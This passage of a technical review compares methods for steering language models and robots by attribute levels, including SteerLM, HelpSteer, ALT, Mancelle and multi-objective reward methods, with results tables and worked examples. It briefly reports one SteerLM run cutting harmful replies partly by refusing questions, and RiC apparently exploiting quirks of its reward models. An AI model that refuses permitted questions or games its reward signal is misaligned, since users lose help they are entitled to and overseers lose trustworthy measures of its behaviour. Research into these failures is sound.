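Dong and colleagues compared AlignDiff with three other ways of producing behavior for a target vector. One copies recorded actions, one predicts the next action from the history of the movement, and one maximizes a learned reward, as an improved version of Guan and colleagues' method. The table gives averages over the three robots for the matching score and for the test in which people sorted three videos by attribute level:

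| Method | Matching score, scripted labels | Matching score, human labels | Sorted correctly, scripted labels | Sorted correctly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 0.285 | 0.296 | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Predicting from history | 0.388 | 0.333 | 38.5% | 23.1% |
| Learned reward | 0.370 | 0.332 | 29.9% | 24.9% |
| AlignDiff | 0.525 | 0.465 | 73.9% | 85.0% |

Three videos can be ordered in six ways, so guessing would give the right order 16.7% of the time. Some scores are lower than that because evaluators could answer "none" when they couldn't tell which level a video showed. AlignDiff's lead over the other methods is convincing because it also appears when people judge the videos.

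All four methods used the same strength model, and none learned from overall pairs. The experiment therefore compares ways of turning attribute labels into behavior and does not test whether attribute labels work better than overall pairs.

With human labels instead of scripted ones, AlignDiff's matching score was lower, but people sorted its videos more accurately. The two matching scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different strength models, each trained on its own kind of label. The sorting test is the better comparison because people were the judges in both cases. Human labels raised sorting accuracy from 70% to 94% for the walker and from 85% to 95% for the hopper, and left it at 66% for the humanoid. They did not improve the average accuracy of any other method, so better labels may be useful only to a planner that can already produce distinct levels of an attribute.

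Cutting the number of scripted labels from 10,000 to 2,000 barely changed the hopper's matching score, from 0.628 to 0.621, but with 500 labels the score fell to 0.526. The hopper has only two attributes, speed and jump height, and scripted labels contain no human error. For an attribute like humanness, the score would probably start to fall at a larger number of labels, judging by the accuracy of the walker's strength model.

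### Adding a reason to a choice

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people to choose between two clips of a simulated car and then name the feature most responsible for their choice. The seven features included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The researchers did not ask people to request a change in the car's driving.

The named feature need not be the one the person cares about most. In Basu and colleagues' model, a feature's chance of being the answer depends on its weight multiplied by the difference between the clips:

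$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Delta_i|}}$$

Here $\theta_f$ is the weight the person gives to feature $f$, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the clips in that feature, and $\beta$ is how reliably she names the main reason. Suppose speed has a weight of 2 and lane position a weight of 1, but the clips differ by 0.5 in speed and by 3 in lane position. The products are 1 and 3, so with $\beta = 1$ she names lane position 88% of the time. A learner that only counted how often she named each feature would wrongly conclude that she gives more weight to lane position than to speed.

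Ten students answered 20 questions that asked only for a choice and 20 that also asked for reasons. They then saw the behavior learned from each set of answers in ten new driving situations. They preferred the behavior learned from choices with reasons 74% of the time, and rated it higher for matching what they wanted and for combining safety with efficiency.

This is good evidence that naming helps, but people also gave more answers when asked for a reason. They gave up to 40, compared with 20 for plain choices, because each question with a reason had two parts. Basu and colleagues do not report answer times, so we can't tell how many more plain choices people could have made in the same session. If naming a reason takes half as long as making a choice, for example, the fair comparison would be with 30 plain choices.

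When the system asked for reasons, it also tended to select pairs of clips that differed in only a few features, because those make the reason more informative. In a pilot test with a few people, choices were much more consistent when the system asked for reasons. The estimate of $\beta$ for the choice itself was 5.65 with reasons and 1.6 without. If two clips' rewards differ by 0.5, a person would pick the better one 94% of the time with reasons and 69% without. Participants in the main study also felt that naming features helped them compare clips, rating this 6.3 out of 7 on average. But clips that differ in fewer features are easier to compare anyway, and the study's design doesn't separate this effect from the effect of giving reasons.

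People don't always know their reasons, so Basu and colleagues also simulated users who could skip the question about features. Skipping improved learning because it removed answers that were close to guesses. But learning became much worse when the system took possible skips into account in selecting questions. The researchers suspect their rule for choosing informative questions interacts badly with the option to skip.

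Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also use the features a person leaves out. In their main example, mushroom foraging, a person picks the better of two mushrooms, says which one's color, shape or weight she prefers, and describes which features mattered. The program treats the features she didn't mention as irrelevant. It swaps their values between the two mushrooms and adds the new pair to the training data with the same label. If she preferred a mushroom because of its color and shape, she should still prefer it after their weights are swapped. When four unmentioned features differ, the possible swaps produce 15 extra training pairs from one answer.

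The assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose color contributes 3 points to her preference and weight contributes 1. The first mushroom wins by 4 points before the swap and by 2 points after it, so the label is right both times. But the training data now contain no sign that weight matters, so the learner will treat her minor preference as no preference. It would also ignore a feature she cares about but forgot to mention.

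In tests on mushrooms and flight bookings, combining feature answers with swapped pairs worked better than either overall pairs or swapped pairs alone. Peng and colleagues' method requires the reward to be a sum over features. They give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size as such. That person could not usefully answer questions about features.

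### Adding a size to a choice

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people watched two clips of a robot serving a drink and moved a slider toward the one they preferred. Each end of the slider meant a strong preference for the clip on that side, and the middle meant no preference. People used the slider to show how much better one clip was overall, not how much a named attribute such as speed should change.

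The learner has to allow for differences in how people use the slider. In Wilde and colleagues' model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches the end. If the largest possible difference is 10 and a person goes to the end for any difference above 7, a difference of 3.5 puts the slider halfway. A more cautious person might go to the end only at 10. The learner estimates this threshold along with the person's preferences.

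The researchers compared the slider with a choice among three answers: the first clip, the second clip, or "about equal". Eighteen people took part in one study and 14 in another, and each gave ten answers of each kind. The system predicted people's later slider positions much better after learning from sliders than after learning from choices. In the second study, where the system chose informative questions, the log-likelihood of ten new answers was −28.8 after sliders and −46.0 after choices. Assuming natural logarithms, the slider-trained model gave each answer a probability about 5.6 times higher on average.

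Predictions were still poor in absolute terms. A forecaster who considered all 21 slider positions equally likely would score −30.4. The slider-trained model scored barely better, and the choice-trained model was often confidently wrong. One reason is noise. The researchers estimated its standard deviation at 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1, from a pilot with three people. With that much noise, the slider can reliably distinguish only three or four levels. Some of the noise may reflect errors in the model of the person rather than careless use of the slider, and Wilde and colleagues say the model may need revision.

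Better predictions did not lead to better behavior in either study. In the first study, which used random questions, people rated the robot's final movement 3.6 out of 5 after sliders and 3.9 after choices. In the second, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2. Neither difference was significant. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good movement in this task, which left little for the slider to improve. In their driving simulations, which had ten features to learn, the slider did produce better behavior.

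A larger study found a similar pattern outside robotics. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, 2026, written in 2022) assigned 360 people to one of six ways of judging text summaries or color-corrected photos. In one of these, people ranked several outputs and spaced them to show how much better one was than another. In the text task, people who used this method were not significantly more satisfied with the final result than people who chose between pairs or gave plain rankings. People judged overall quality in both this study and Wilde and colleagues' work, so neither shows whether "slightly" and "much" help when a user is correcting a named attribute.

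### Time and ease

More informative answers might simply take more effort. The evidence on this is mixed:

| Study | Feedback | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Typed request about one clip | 11.3% less time per answer than overall pairs; 9 of 10 people found it time-efficient, against 1 of 10 for pairs, but only 6 found it convenient, against 8 |
| Basu and colleagues | Overall pair plus the main reason | People found the extra question useful (5.8 out of 7) |
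| Peng and colleagues | Overall pair plus answers about features | No significant increase in effort |
| Wilde and colleagues | Slider between two clips | Harder than choosing: 3.8 against 4.5 out of 5 for ease in the first study, 3.6 against 4.6 in the second |
| Ou and colleagues | Ranking with gaps | More time per round than pairs; no significant difference in time from plain rankings |

Participants in Yang and colleagues' study found typing a request faster but less convenient than picking a clip, so time alone doesn't fully measure effort. Typed requests also varied more in how long they took, partly because some people wrote long sentences. A menu of attributes would remove the typing.

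Saying how large a difference is seems to take more effort when people judge one pair at a time. Wilde and colleagues' participants found the slider harder than a plain choice, whereas Ou and colleagues' participants took about as long to rank outputs with gaps as without them. A person arranging several outputs can see the differences side by side. But Ou and colleagues assigned each person to only one interface, and their times come from careful users because they excluded people who answered very quickly.

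In Ou and colleagues' study, people who rated one output at a time went through more rounds than people who compared two, and in the text task they also spent longer on each output. Rating a single output requires a person to keep a stable scale in mind, while someone comparing two can use one as a reference point for the other. A request such as "more softly" also has a reference point, the clip the person has just watched, which may partly explain why people can make such requests quickly.

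## Language models trained on text labelled with attribute levels

Researchers at NVIDIA trained attribute-controlled language models on ratings of single replies, even though raters must keep a stable scale in mind. Cost was one reason, since the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of replies. Ratings also suit conditioning, which trains a model to take attribute levels as input so that a user can set them later.

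A user of such a model asks for a level, such as verbosity 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. To carry out a request like "slightly more concise", someone has to work out the level of the last reply and choose a lower one. The smallest possible change on this scale is a quarter of the range.

### SteerLM in four steps

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from AlignDiff's, proposed the method in *SteerLM* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. They started from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers had rated each reply, and kept seven of its 13 attributes, including quality, humor, creativity and toxicity.

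1. **Train a predictor.** A language model reads a prompt and a reply, then writes the reply's attribute levels as a line of text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Each level is a whole number from 0 to 9.
2. **Label a larger corpus.** The predictor rates about 349,000 further conversations that had no attribute ratings. It also re-rates the Open Assistant replies, to even out differences between strict and lenient raters.
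3. **Fine-tune the language model.** A second model learns to write each reply when given the prompt and the reply's levels.
4. **Add the model's own replies (optional).** The model writes new replies with quality set to 9. The predictor rates them, and the model trains on them with the predictor's levels as labels.

The user then supplies a prompt and chooses the levels. In the third step, let $x$ be the prompt, $v$ the levels, and $y_t$ the reply's token (a word or part of a word) at position $t$. The loss is

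$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

This is the usual loss for training a language model, with $v$ added to the input so that the model can learn from bad replies as well as good ones. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate a rude reply, but here the reply serves as an example of high toxicity. Dong and colleagues therefore trained on all 48,800 Open Assistant conversations, including the poor ones.

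### The HelpSteer labels

The NVIDIA team saw faults in its models' replies, such as factual errors and wordiness, that Open Assistant's ratings did not cover. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore had about 200 people rate 37,120 replies on five attributes, each from 0 to 4.

Suppose a child asks why leaves change color in autumn. The model replies that trees stop making green chlorophyll as the days get shorter, which lets the yellow pigments underneath show. A rater might label this invented reply as follows:

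| Attribute | What the rater judges | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the reply is overall | 3 | It answers most of the question |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and complete | 3 | It doesn't explain red leaves |
| Coherence | Whether the reply is clear, consistent and free of repetition | 4 | It gives one clear explanation |
| Complexity | How advanced the language is, from a child's to an expert's | 1 | It uses only one or two technical words |
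| Verbosity | How wordy the reply is | 1 | It is a single sentence |

Almost every user wants helpfulness, correctness and coherence set to 4. Reasonable users differ on how much complexity and verbosity they want, so those two attributes most need an adjustable setting.

Raters also agree less about these two than about helpfulness or correctness. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each of 21,362 newer replies, and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. After the team and its contractor had discarded about half of all the ratings, kappa was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for both complexity and coherence. The last filter removed replies on which raters disagreed widely about helpfulness, so it hardly improved agreement about complexity.

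Some combinations of levels are also rare in the data. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 in the 2024 ratings, so a model would have few training examples of helpful but incorrect replies, which a user might want for a character in a story.

### Why replies can miss the requested level

SteerLM's loss measures how well the model predicts existing text. It does not measure whether the model's own replies match the attribute levels in the request.

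If some training labels are wrong, a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still write replies at the wrong level. Suppose 30% of the training replies labelled verbosity 4 are really level 2. A model that fits these data perfectly will write a level-2 reply 30% of the time when a user asks for level 4.

The model can also predict its training text fairly well without relying much on the levels. If a reply opens with two short, plain sentences, the third will probably be plain too, so the complexity label adds little information. If the model then opens its own reply in the wrong style, it could continue in that style despite the label.

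The optional fourth step doesn't correct this. If the target is quality 9 and the predictor rates the model's reply 6, the reply becomes a training example of quality 6, with no penalty for missing the target.

### SteerLM 2.0

The 2024 paper acknowledges that SteerLM does not explicitly enforce the requested levels, and it proposes SteerLM 2.0 as a correction. The new method defines an ideal model with Bayes' rule. For a prompt $x$ and requested levels $a$, the ideal probability of a reply $y$ is

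$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

The last term is the probability that an ordinary model, which is not given attribute levels, would write the reply. The term before it is the predictor's probability that the reply has the requested levels. The ideal model therefore gives higher probability to replies that are both natural and likely to match those levels.

Training then reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ideal model and the real one. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match. Nobody can list every possible reply, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from samples:

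1. The SteerLM model writes ten replies to a prompt at the requested levels.
2. The program divides each reply's ideal probability by the probability with which the model sampled it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the ideal weights.
3. It calculates a second set of weights in the same way from the probabilities of the model in training.
4. Training makes a reply more likely if its ideal weight is higher than its current weight, and less likely if it is lower.

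For example, the predictor might give three replies to a request for verbosity 1 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of having that level. If the ordinary model and the sampling model both consider the three replies equally likely, these probabilities are the ideal weights. The current weights start at 0.33 each, so training pushes the first reply up with a strength of 0.27 and the others down with strengths of 0.03 and 0.23. Training now penalizes the model for replies that miss the request.

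The correction depends on which replies the model samples. If all ten are too long, their weights still add up to 1, so training favors the least bad of them. The correction also reproduces the predictor's mistakes.

In theory, this training should cover many combinations of levels. Wang and colleagues wanted good replies, so they trained on only one combination, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence set to 4 and complexity and verbosity set to 2. They did not report how closely replies matched these levels, or whether the correction brought replies closer to any other combination.

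### Quality scores and a small test of control

Most published results for these models measure overall quality with the requested attribute levels held fixed. In the first SteerLM study, GPT-4 scored replies to 80 prompts, and the largest SteerLM model's total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's. The requested levels were 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute on every prompt.

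The 2023 HelpSteer study tested models on MT Bench, a set of two-part questions, with GPT-4 scoring the answers out of 10. A SteerLM model scored 7.54, while a model trained on the same replies without attribute levels scored 6.29, so labelling good and bad replies helped the model produce good ones. The best competing method, reinforcement learning on pairs of replies compared for overall quality, scored 7.21.

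The 2024 study compared SteerLM with two ways of optimizing preferences. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes a learned reward, and DPO (direct preference optimization) trains directly on overall pairs. Each cell gives the score from the last round of training:

| Method | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 39.9 |
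| DPO | 8.09 | 42.5 |

SteerLM 2.0 came first on MT Bench and last on Arena Hard, which contains many coding problems. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have overtaken all the models compared. They are also weak evidence about steerability, since a single fixed setting tests only one target vector.

The 2023 study includes one short test of changing the settings. Raising complexity increased the average reading level from grade 8.5 to 9.1, and raising verbosity increased the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters. The verbosity setting clearly works, but the change in reading level is small. In Chang and colleagues' rewriting test, "slightly" covered any change of up to about two grades.

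The reading-level formula may understate the effect, because it measures only the length of words and sentences. In the study's example, the simple explanation of gravity describes a force that pulls things together, while the complex one brings in the curvature of spacetime. Wang and colleagues don't report whether raising complexity also made replies longer, so the test can't reveal side effects. They also don't compare the level of each reply with the level requested.

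A further experiment suggests that the attributes are entangled. The researchers retrained the model without some of the labels and kept the remaining HelpSteer settings at 4. Replies averaged 1,193 characters with all the labels, 1,022 without verbosity, and 825 without any of the five HelpSteer attributes. The verbosity label alone accounts for less than half of the added length, so requests for the other four attributes seem to lengthen replies too.

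### Written feedback instead of numbers

In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) tested whether phrases such as "very helpful" make better labels than numbers such as "helpful:2". A language model must be trained to interpret the number, but the phrase already appears many times in the text it has been trained on. Their method, ALT, repeats three steps: the model writes several replies to each prompt, a program labels each reply with a phrase, and the model trains to write the reply given the prompt and the phrase. From the second round on, the model is prompted for replies that fit the most desirable phrase.

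For dialogue, GPT-3.5 sorted replies into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". For comparison, the researchers built a SteerLM version that received the same judgments as numbers, so "Harmless and very helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:2".

Over 20 rounds, ALT increased the number of replies in the best category by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. The SteerLM version also produced fewer harmful replies, but partly by refusing questions or giving irrelevant answers, and it did not increase the number of replies in either helpful category.

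This result favors phrases, but something besides the labels may have gone wrong in the SteerLM run. Its text became very unlikely according to a reference language model, and its sample reply repeats strange sentences. The run also trained repeatedly on the model's own replies, whereas the original SteerLM trains once on existing conversations.

On the same dialogue task, ALT produced fewer harmful replies than a DPO model and nearly matched it overall. The DPO model's replies were about twice as long, and more than 70% of them reached the length limit. ALT also had the advantage of training on GPT-3.5's categories, which the researchers then used to count the results.

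In two other tasks, a reward model scored the language model's outputs and a program divided them into five bands. ALT labelled each band with a phrase. It was compared with Quark, an older method that labelled each band with a special token the model had never seen before.

| Task | ALT | Quark | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worst toxicity in 25 continuations of a prompt (lower is better) | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.218 |
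| Share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to PPO's | 50% | 36% | Not applicable |

The phrases contain no more information about an output than the tokens do, so ALT's lead over Quark probably comes from what the model had already learned about words like "nontoxic" and "excellent". ALT's lead over PPO on toxicity is less certain because PPO's score comes from an earlier study, and the online service that measures toxicity had since changed. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues re-evaluated the same Quark model with the newer version, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148.

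On summarization, ALT matched PPO using 19,000 training prompts, while PPO used 116,000. But ALT generated and scored 96 summaries for each prompt, so it did not necessarily need fewer judgments.

All of these labels were preset phrases. When GPT-3.5 instead wrote a short comment on each summary in its own words, training on these comments did not help. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary.

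In the ALT experiments, the researchers always asked the model for the best category, never a middle one such as "slightly toxic", so the results don't show whether the model learned the whole scale or only its top end.

### A separate input during pretraining

SteerLM and ALT add labels after a model has already learned to write without them, and they put the labels in the same stream of text as the user's prompt. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained two models, Mancelle-3B and the smaller Mancelle-400M, with a separate input for attributes from the start of pretraining.

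Raters could not label billions of words, so the researchers took their labels from the internal activity of another language model, Gemma 3. For Mancelle-3B, the procedure was as follows:

1. A program splits web documents into segments of 128 tokens.
2. Gemma 3 reads each segment. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features with recognizable meanings, records which of its 65,536 features are active.
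3. Filtering and grouping reduce these features to 844 units, each with a short description.
4. For each segment, the program selects up to 48 of the most active units as positive tokens and up to 48 other units, mostly inactive ones, as negative tokens. It leaves out the rest.
5. An encoder reads these tokens and passes the result to the part of the model that writes text. That part can read from the encoder but cannot change what is in it.

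The model benefits from reading this input only if the units reveal something that the preceding text does not. Let $C$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ its units. If $H$ is the average uncertainty about the next segment, the most that the units can save is

$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C)$$

If the text so far leaves four equally likely topics for the next segment, units that identify the topic can reduce the prediction loss by 2 bits. If the text already makes the topic obvious, they don't reduce the loss, and training doesn't teach the model to use them. SteerLM's labels also help prediction only when they add information that the preceding text lacks. Castillo and colleagues increased the amount that units could add by cutting documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffling the continuations, which made the preceding text a poorer guide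 to what followed.

When Mancelle writes, it has no units for the next segment, so it predicts them and uses the prediction as input. A user steers the model by mixing these predictions with settings for the desired concept. At strength 0 the model uses only its own predictions, and at strength 6 only the user's settings. Each unit is positive, negative or absent, so any gradation has to come from this mixing.

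The researchers can calculate a concept's settings from examples of text with and without it, or from a one-sentence description typed by a user. In the second method, a program compares the sentence with the descriptions of the 844 units and gives each unit a score from −1 to 1. Used alone, this method produced settings with a similarity of only 0.03 to those calculated from examples, where 1 would mean the same direction. A correction learned from other concepts raised the similarity to 0.41.

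Descriptions also fail when they ask the model to avoid something. When the researchers described a concept as unwanted, the model expressed it more strongly, presumably because the description still matched the units for that concept. Describing the concept positively and reversing the sign of its settings worked. A system built this way would need to separate "less" from the attribute's name before looking up the units.

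### Steering strength and fluency

Castillo and colleagues tested 100 concepts with ten instructions each. A language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it included the concept and, separately, for fluency. The comparisons include steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activity while it writes. Each row shows results at the strength with the highest concept score.

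| Model | Source of steering | Concept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Settings from examples | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B | One-sentence description | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompt | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Steering vector | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering vector | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Mancelle-400M | Settings from examples | 1.51 | 0.85 |
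| Mancelle-400M | One-sentence description | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| Matched 400M control | Prompt | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Matched 400M control | Steering vector | 1.43 | 0.05 |

Steering vectors reached high concept scores only when the text was incoherent. A weaker steering vector on Pythia kept the text readable but scored 0.50 for the concept. The control model is the cleanest comparison because it had almost as many parameters as Mancelle-400M and trained on the same documents. At similar fluency, Mancelle-400M's concept score was about twice that of the prompted control.

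The strength setting is poorly calibrated. On Mancelle-3B, the concept score rose from 0.27 at strength 0 to 0.37 at strength 3, then to 0.57, 1.00 and 1.31 at strengths 4, 5 and 6. The first half of the scale has almost no effect, and a user who moved the setting from 1 to 2 would see no difference. The last two steps account for about 70% of the increase.

Most of the concepts are topics, such as ecology or mortgages, rather than attributes like formality. In one example, the instruction is a question about why Kobe beef is so expensive, and the concept is loans. At full strength, Mancelle-3B describes the beef as a financial asset with a favorable credit risk. This counts as successful steering, but it doesn't show that the same input could make an answer slightly more formal.

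The separate input may also reduce general ability. Mancelle-400M got 21% to 25% of multiple-choice questions right, which is about the level of chance, while the matched control got 30% to 36%. Mancelle-3B scored slightly below Pythia on a combined measure. Castillo and colleagues attribute the 3B model's lower score to repeating the same documents nearly ten times, but repetition can't easily explain the gap at 400M, where both models trained for the same number of steps on the same sources.

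### Is a prompt enough?

A user can already type "use simpler words", so trained attribute levels need some advantage over a prompt. The SteerLM, HelpSteer and ALT studies did not compare their settings with a written request for the same change; only Castillo and colleagues did.

An ordinary prompt steered Qwen2.5-3B about as strongly as Mancelle-3B's settings steered that model; the difference of 0.11 was within the margin of error. The prompted replies were much more fluent. SmolLM3-3B gave a similar result. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B had both trained on more than 20 times as much text as Mancelle-3B and had far more fine-tuning, so the comparison is stronger evidence of what users can get from an existing model than of which method is better.

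The same kind of prompt barely worked on Pythia, which had less training in following instructions. The researchers then trained Pythia further on 361,000 replies written around a given concept, each prompted with an instruction for that concept. Its concept score rose from 0.45 to 1.61, higher than Mancelle-3B's 1.31, and its fluency was 1.08. Castillo and colleagues point out that the test favored this version of Pythia, because its instructions had the same form in training and testing. Even so, the result shows that strong steering doesn't require a separate input. Mancelle's clearer advantage was that its steering generally held up better when someone added text telling the model to drop the concept.

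The matched 400M control did not receive this extra training. Its fine-tuning data included replies written around concepts, but the prompts did not mention the concepts, so the control could not learn the connection. Its score of 0.76 may therefore understate what prompting could achieve at that size.

The researchers also trained a SteerLM-style version of Pythia on most of the same replies. Its prompts listed up to four of Mancelle's units, each with a level from 0 to 10. The model scored 1.13, lower than the 1.61 for written instructions, though four short labels may describe a concept less fully than an instruction does. The program set the levels automatically for each concept, and the researchers did not vary them. Numeric levels could still work better than written instructions for fine adjustments, but testing this would require requesting the same attribute at several levels with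 each method and measuring how close each reply came to the requested level.

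## Models optimized with a separate reward or preference for each attribute

SteerLM learns by imitating text that already has attribute labels. Reinforcement learning offers another route: a language model writes its own replies, and a separate reward model scores them on each attribute. The user supplies weights that set how much each attribute counts. With a weight $w$ on humor and the rest on helpfulness, the total reward is

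$$R = w\,R_{\text{humor}} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{helpful}}$$

Unlike a single score fitted to overall preference pairs, this reward has an adjustable weight, $w$, that sets how much helpfulness can be traded for humor. At $w = 0.7$, one extra point of humor offsets a loss of up to 2.3 points of helpfulness. The weight alone does not determine how humorous the reply becomes, because that also depends on which trade-offs the prompt allows.

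Suppose humor $h$ and helpfulness $q$ are each scored from 0 to 1. For a wedding toast, the best possible replies might lie on the curve $h^2 + q^2 = 1$. A weight of 0.7 on humor and 0.3 on helpfulness then selects a reply with humor 0.92 and helpfulness 0.39. A question about tax forms leaves less room for jokes. If its humor score cannot exceed 0.4 and the best replies lie on $(h/0.4)^2 + q^2 = 1$, the same weights select a reply with humor 0.27 and helpfulness 0.73.

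He and colleagues give a more extreme case, a simulated fisherman who spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood. Half of his attempts succeed, so he ends up with about 100 items however he divides his time. With weights of 0.7 on wood and 0.3 on fish, gathering only wood earns a reward of 70, while a 70/30 split earns 58. Unless the weights are equal, he earns the most by collecting only the item with the higher weight. In their experiments, agents trained on weighted rewards tended to collect mostly one or the other.

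The curves in these examples are Pareto fronts, sets of outcomes in which one score can rise only if another falls. A small change in the weights makes a small change in behavior if the front is sharply curved, but can reverse the behavior completely if it is straight. So no fixed change in the weights will always make a model "slightly funnier".

### Where the weights enter

In the oldest approach, researchers give each reward a fixed weight and train a language model on the weighted sum. They have to train a new model for each new set of weights.

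Rewarded Soups, from 2023, needs only one model per attribute. To weight humor at 0.7 and helpfulness at 0.3, it averages the two models' parameters in those proportions. The method doesn't train the blend, so it relies on blends of good models also being good.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), from 2024, uses one model for every weighting of the rewards. The model learns from text with the reward scores written into the prompt, much as SteerLM learns from attribute levels. A formula converts the user's weights into target scores, but each reward's range must be known in advance.

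Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, compared training times for harmlessness and helpfulness. Training a separate model for each of eleven weightings took 102 hours on one GPU, while Rewarded Soups took 19 and RiC took 20. They also rescored every method's replies with reward models not used in training. RiC's results fell sharply, which suggests it had learned the quirks of particular reward models instead of the attributes those models were meant to measure.

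### MOC and its matching penalty

He and colleagues' MOC (multi-objective control) also trains one model, but it adds a penalty for replies whose scores don't match the weights. Training repeats these steps:

1. A program picks one of eleven weightings, such as 0.7 for humor and 0.3 for helpfulness, and writes the numbers at the front of a prompt.
2. The language model writes a reply, and one reward model per attribute scores it.
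3. The program calculates the weighted reward, along with a penalty for any large gap between the scores and the requested numbers.
4. It balances the two goals, where possible choosing a mixture that makes progress on both.
5. PPO updates the language model.

If $\mathbf{R}$ is the list of average scores and $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of weights, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\ \text{MSE}(\mathbf{R}, \mathbf{p}) - 0.1\big)$$

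where MSE is the mean squared error. In the fishing simulation, this term made the difference between choosing one activity and dividing the time. A single MOC agent, given a weight as input, ended up close to the requested proportions.

For language models, the penalty only loosely ties each attribute's score to its weight. Neighboring weightings differ by only 0.1, but errors of 0.3 on both attributes give a mean squared error of 0.09, which incurs no penalty. The score that a weight corresponds to also shifts during training, because He and colleagues rescale each reward so that its running average becomes 1 and a score two standard deviations below that average becomes 0. A humor request of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a score 0.6 standard deviations below the current average, while the weighted reward pushes the score upward.

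The weights must also add up to 1, so with two attributes, raising the weight for humor always lowers the weight for helpfulness. A user cannot ask for a lot of both or little of both.

The penalty still helps considerably. He and colleagues retrained the model with each part of the objective removed and tested it at eleven weightings, which make 55 pairs to put in order:

| Training objective | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the wrong order | Hypervolume |
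|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward and matching penalty | 0.96 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Weighted reward only | 0.56 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Matching penalty only | 0.02 | 27 | 1.9 |

With the penalty alone, the order was no better than chance. A model apparently has to learn from the weighted reward how to raise each score before it can learn to balance them.

### Requested order and reward area

In the main test on humor and helpfulness, He and colleagues measured the balance between the two rewards as an angle on a graph. The Kendall correlation between these angles and the weights was 1.00 for MOC, the separately trained models and Rewarded Soups. It was 0.78 for RiC, meaning about six of 55 pairs were in the wrong order.

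Control weakened when the researchers added harmlessness as a third attribute. With MOC, the correlation between an attribute's weight and its reward was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humor and 0.51 for helpfulness. RiC's correlations averaged 0.33.

MOC's clearer advantage was in hypervolume, where it scored 14.176 on humor and helpfulness against RiC's 6.692. With two attributes, hypervolume is the total area covered by a set of rectangles, counting any overlap once. Each output has one rectangle, which stretches from a reference point representing poor scores to the output's own scores. If the reference point is (0, 0), outputs at (3, 1) and (1, 2) have rectangles with areas of 3 and 2 that overlap by 1, so their hypervolume is 4. Hypervolume increases when the outputs score higher or cover more of the front.

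The ratio between two areas depends on the reference point, so MOC's replies aren't necessarily twice as good. An output at (2, 2) has four times the area of one at (1, 1) when measured from (0, 0), but 1.6 times when measured from (−3, −3). He and colleagues used (−3, −3) in a further test on weightings absent from training, where the areas for humor and helpfulness averaged 18.3 for MOC and 16.5 for RiC. MOC's lead is much smaller in this test, although the two tests aren't directly comparable because these weightings also covered less of the front.

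Reward scores can also fail to reflect poor writing. Asked in a test prompt how to get close to a crocodile safely, MOC's model recommends wearing a really big hat when all the weight is on humor. When the attributes are weighted equally, it suggests enchantments, leather armor and protection for "your scaley skintemps", which is neither helpful nor a recognizable joke.

### Choosing which weightings to practice

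A model that takes attribute weights as input has to be trained on many different weightings. Lee and colleagues found that the best mix of weightings depends on the attributes. Of three fixed mixes, the one concentrated near equal weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humor and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the mix during training by estimating which weightings currently yield the lowest weighted reward and training the model on those more often.

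MAESTRO took 9 hours to train, less than half as long as any method it was compared with, and covered the largest area on all three pairs of attributes tested. It was not compared with MOC.

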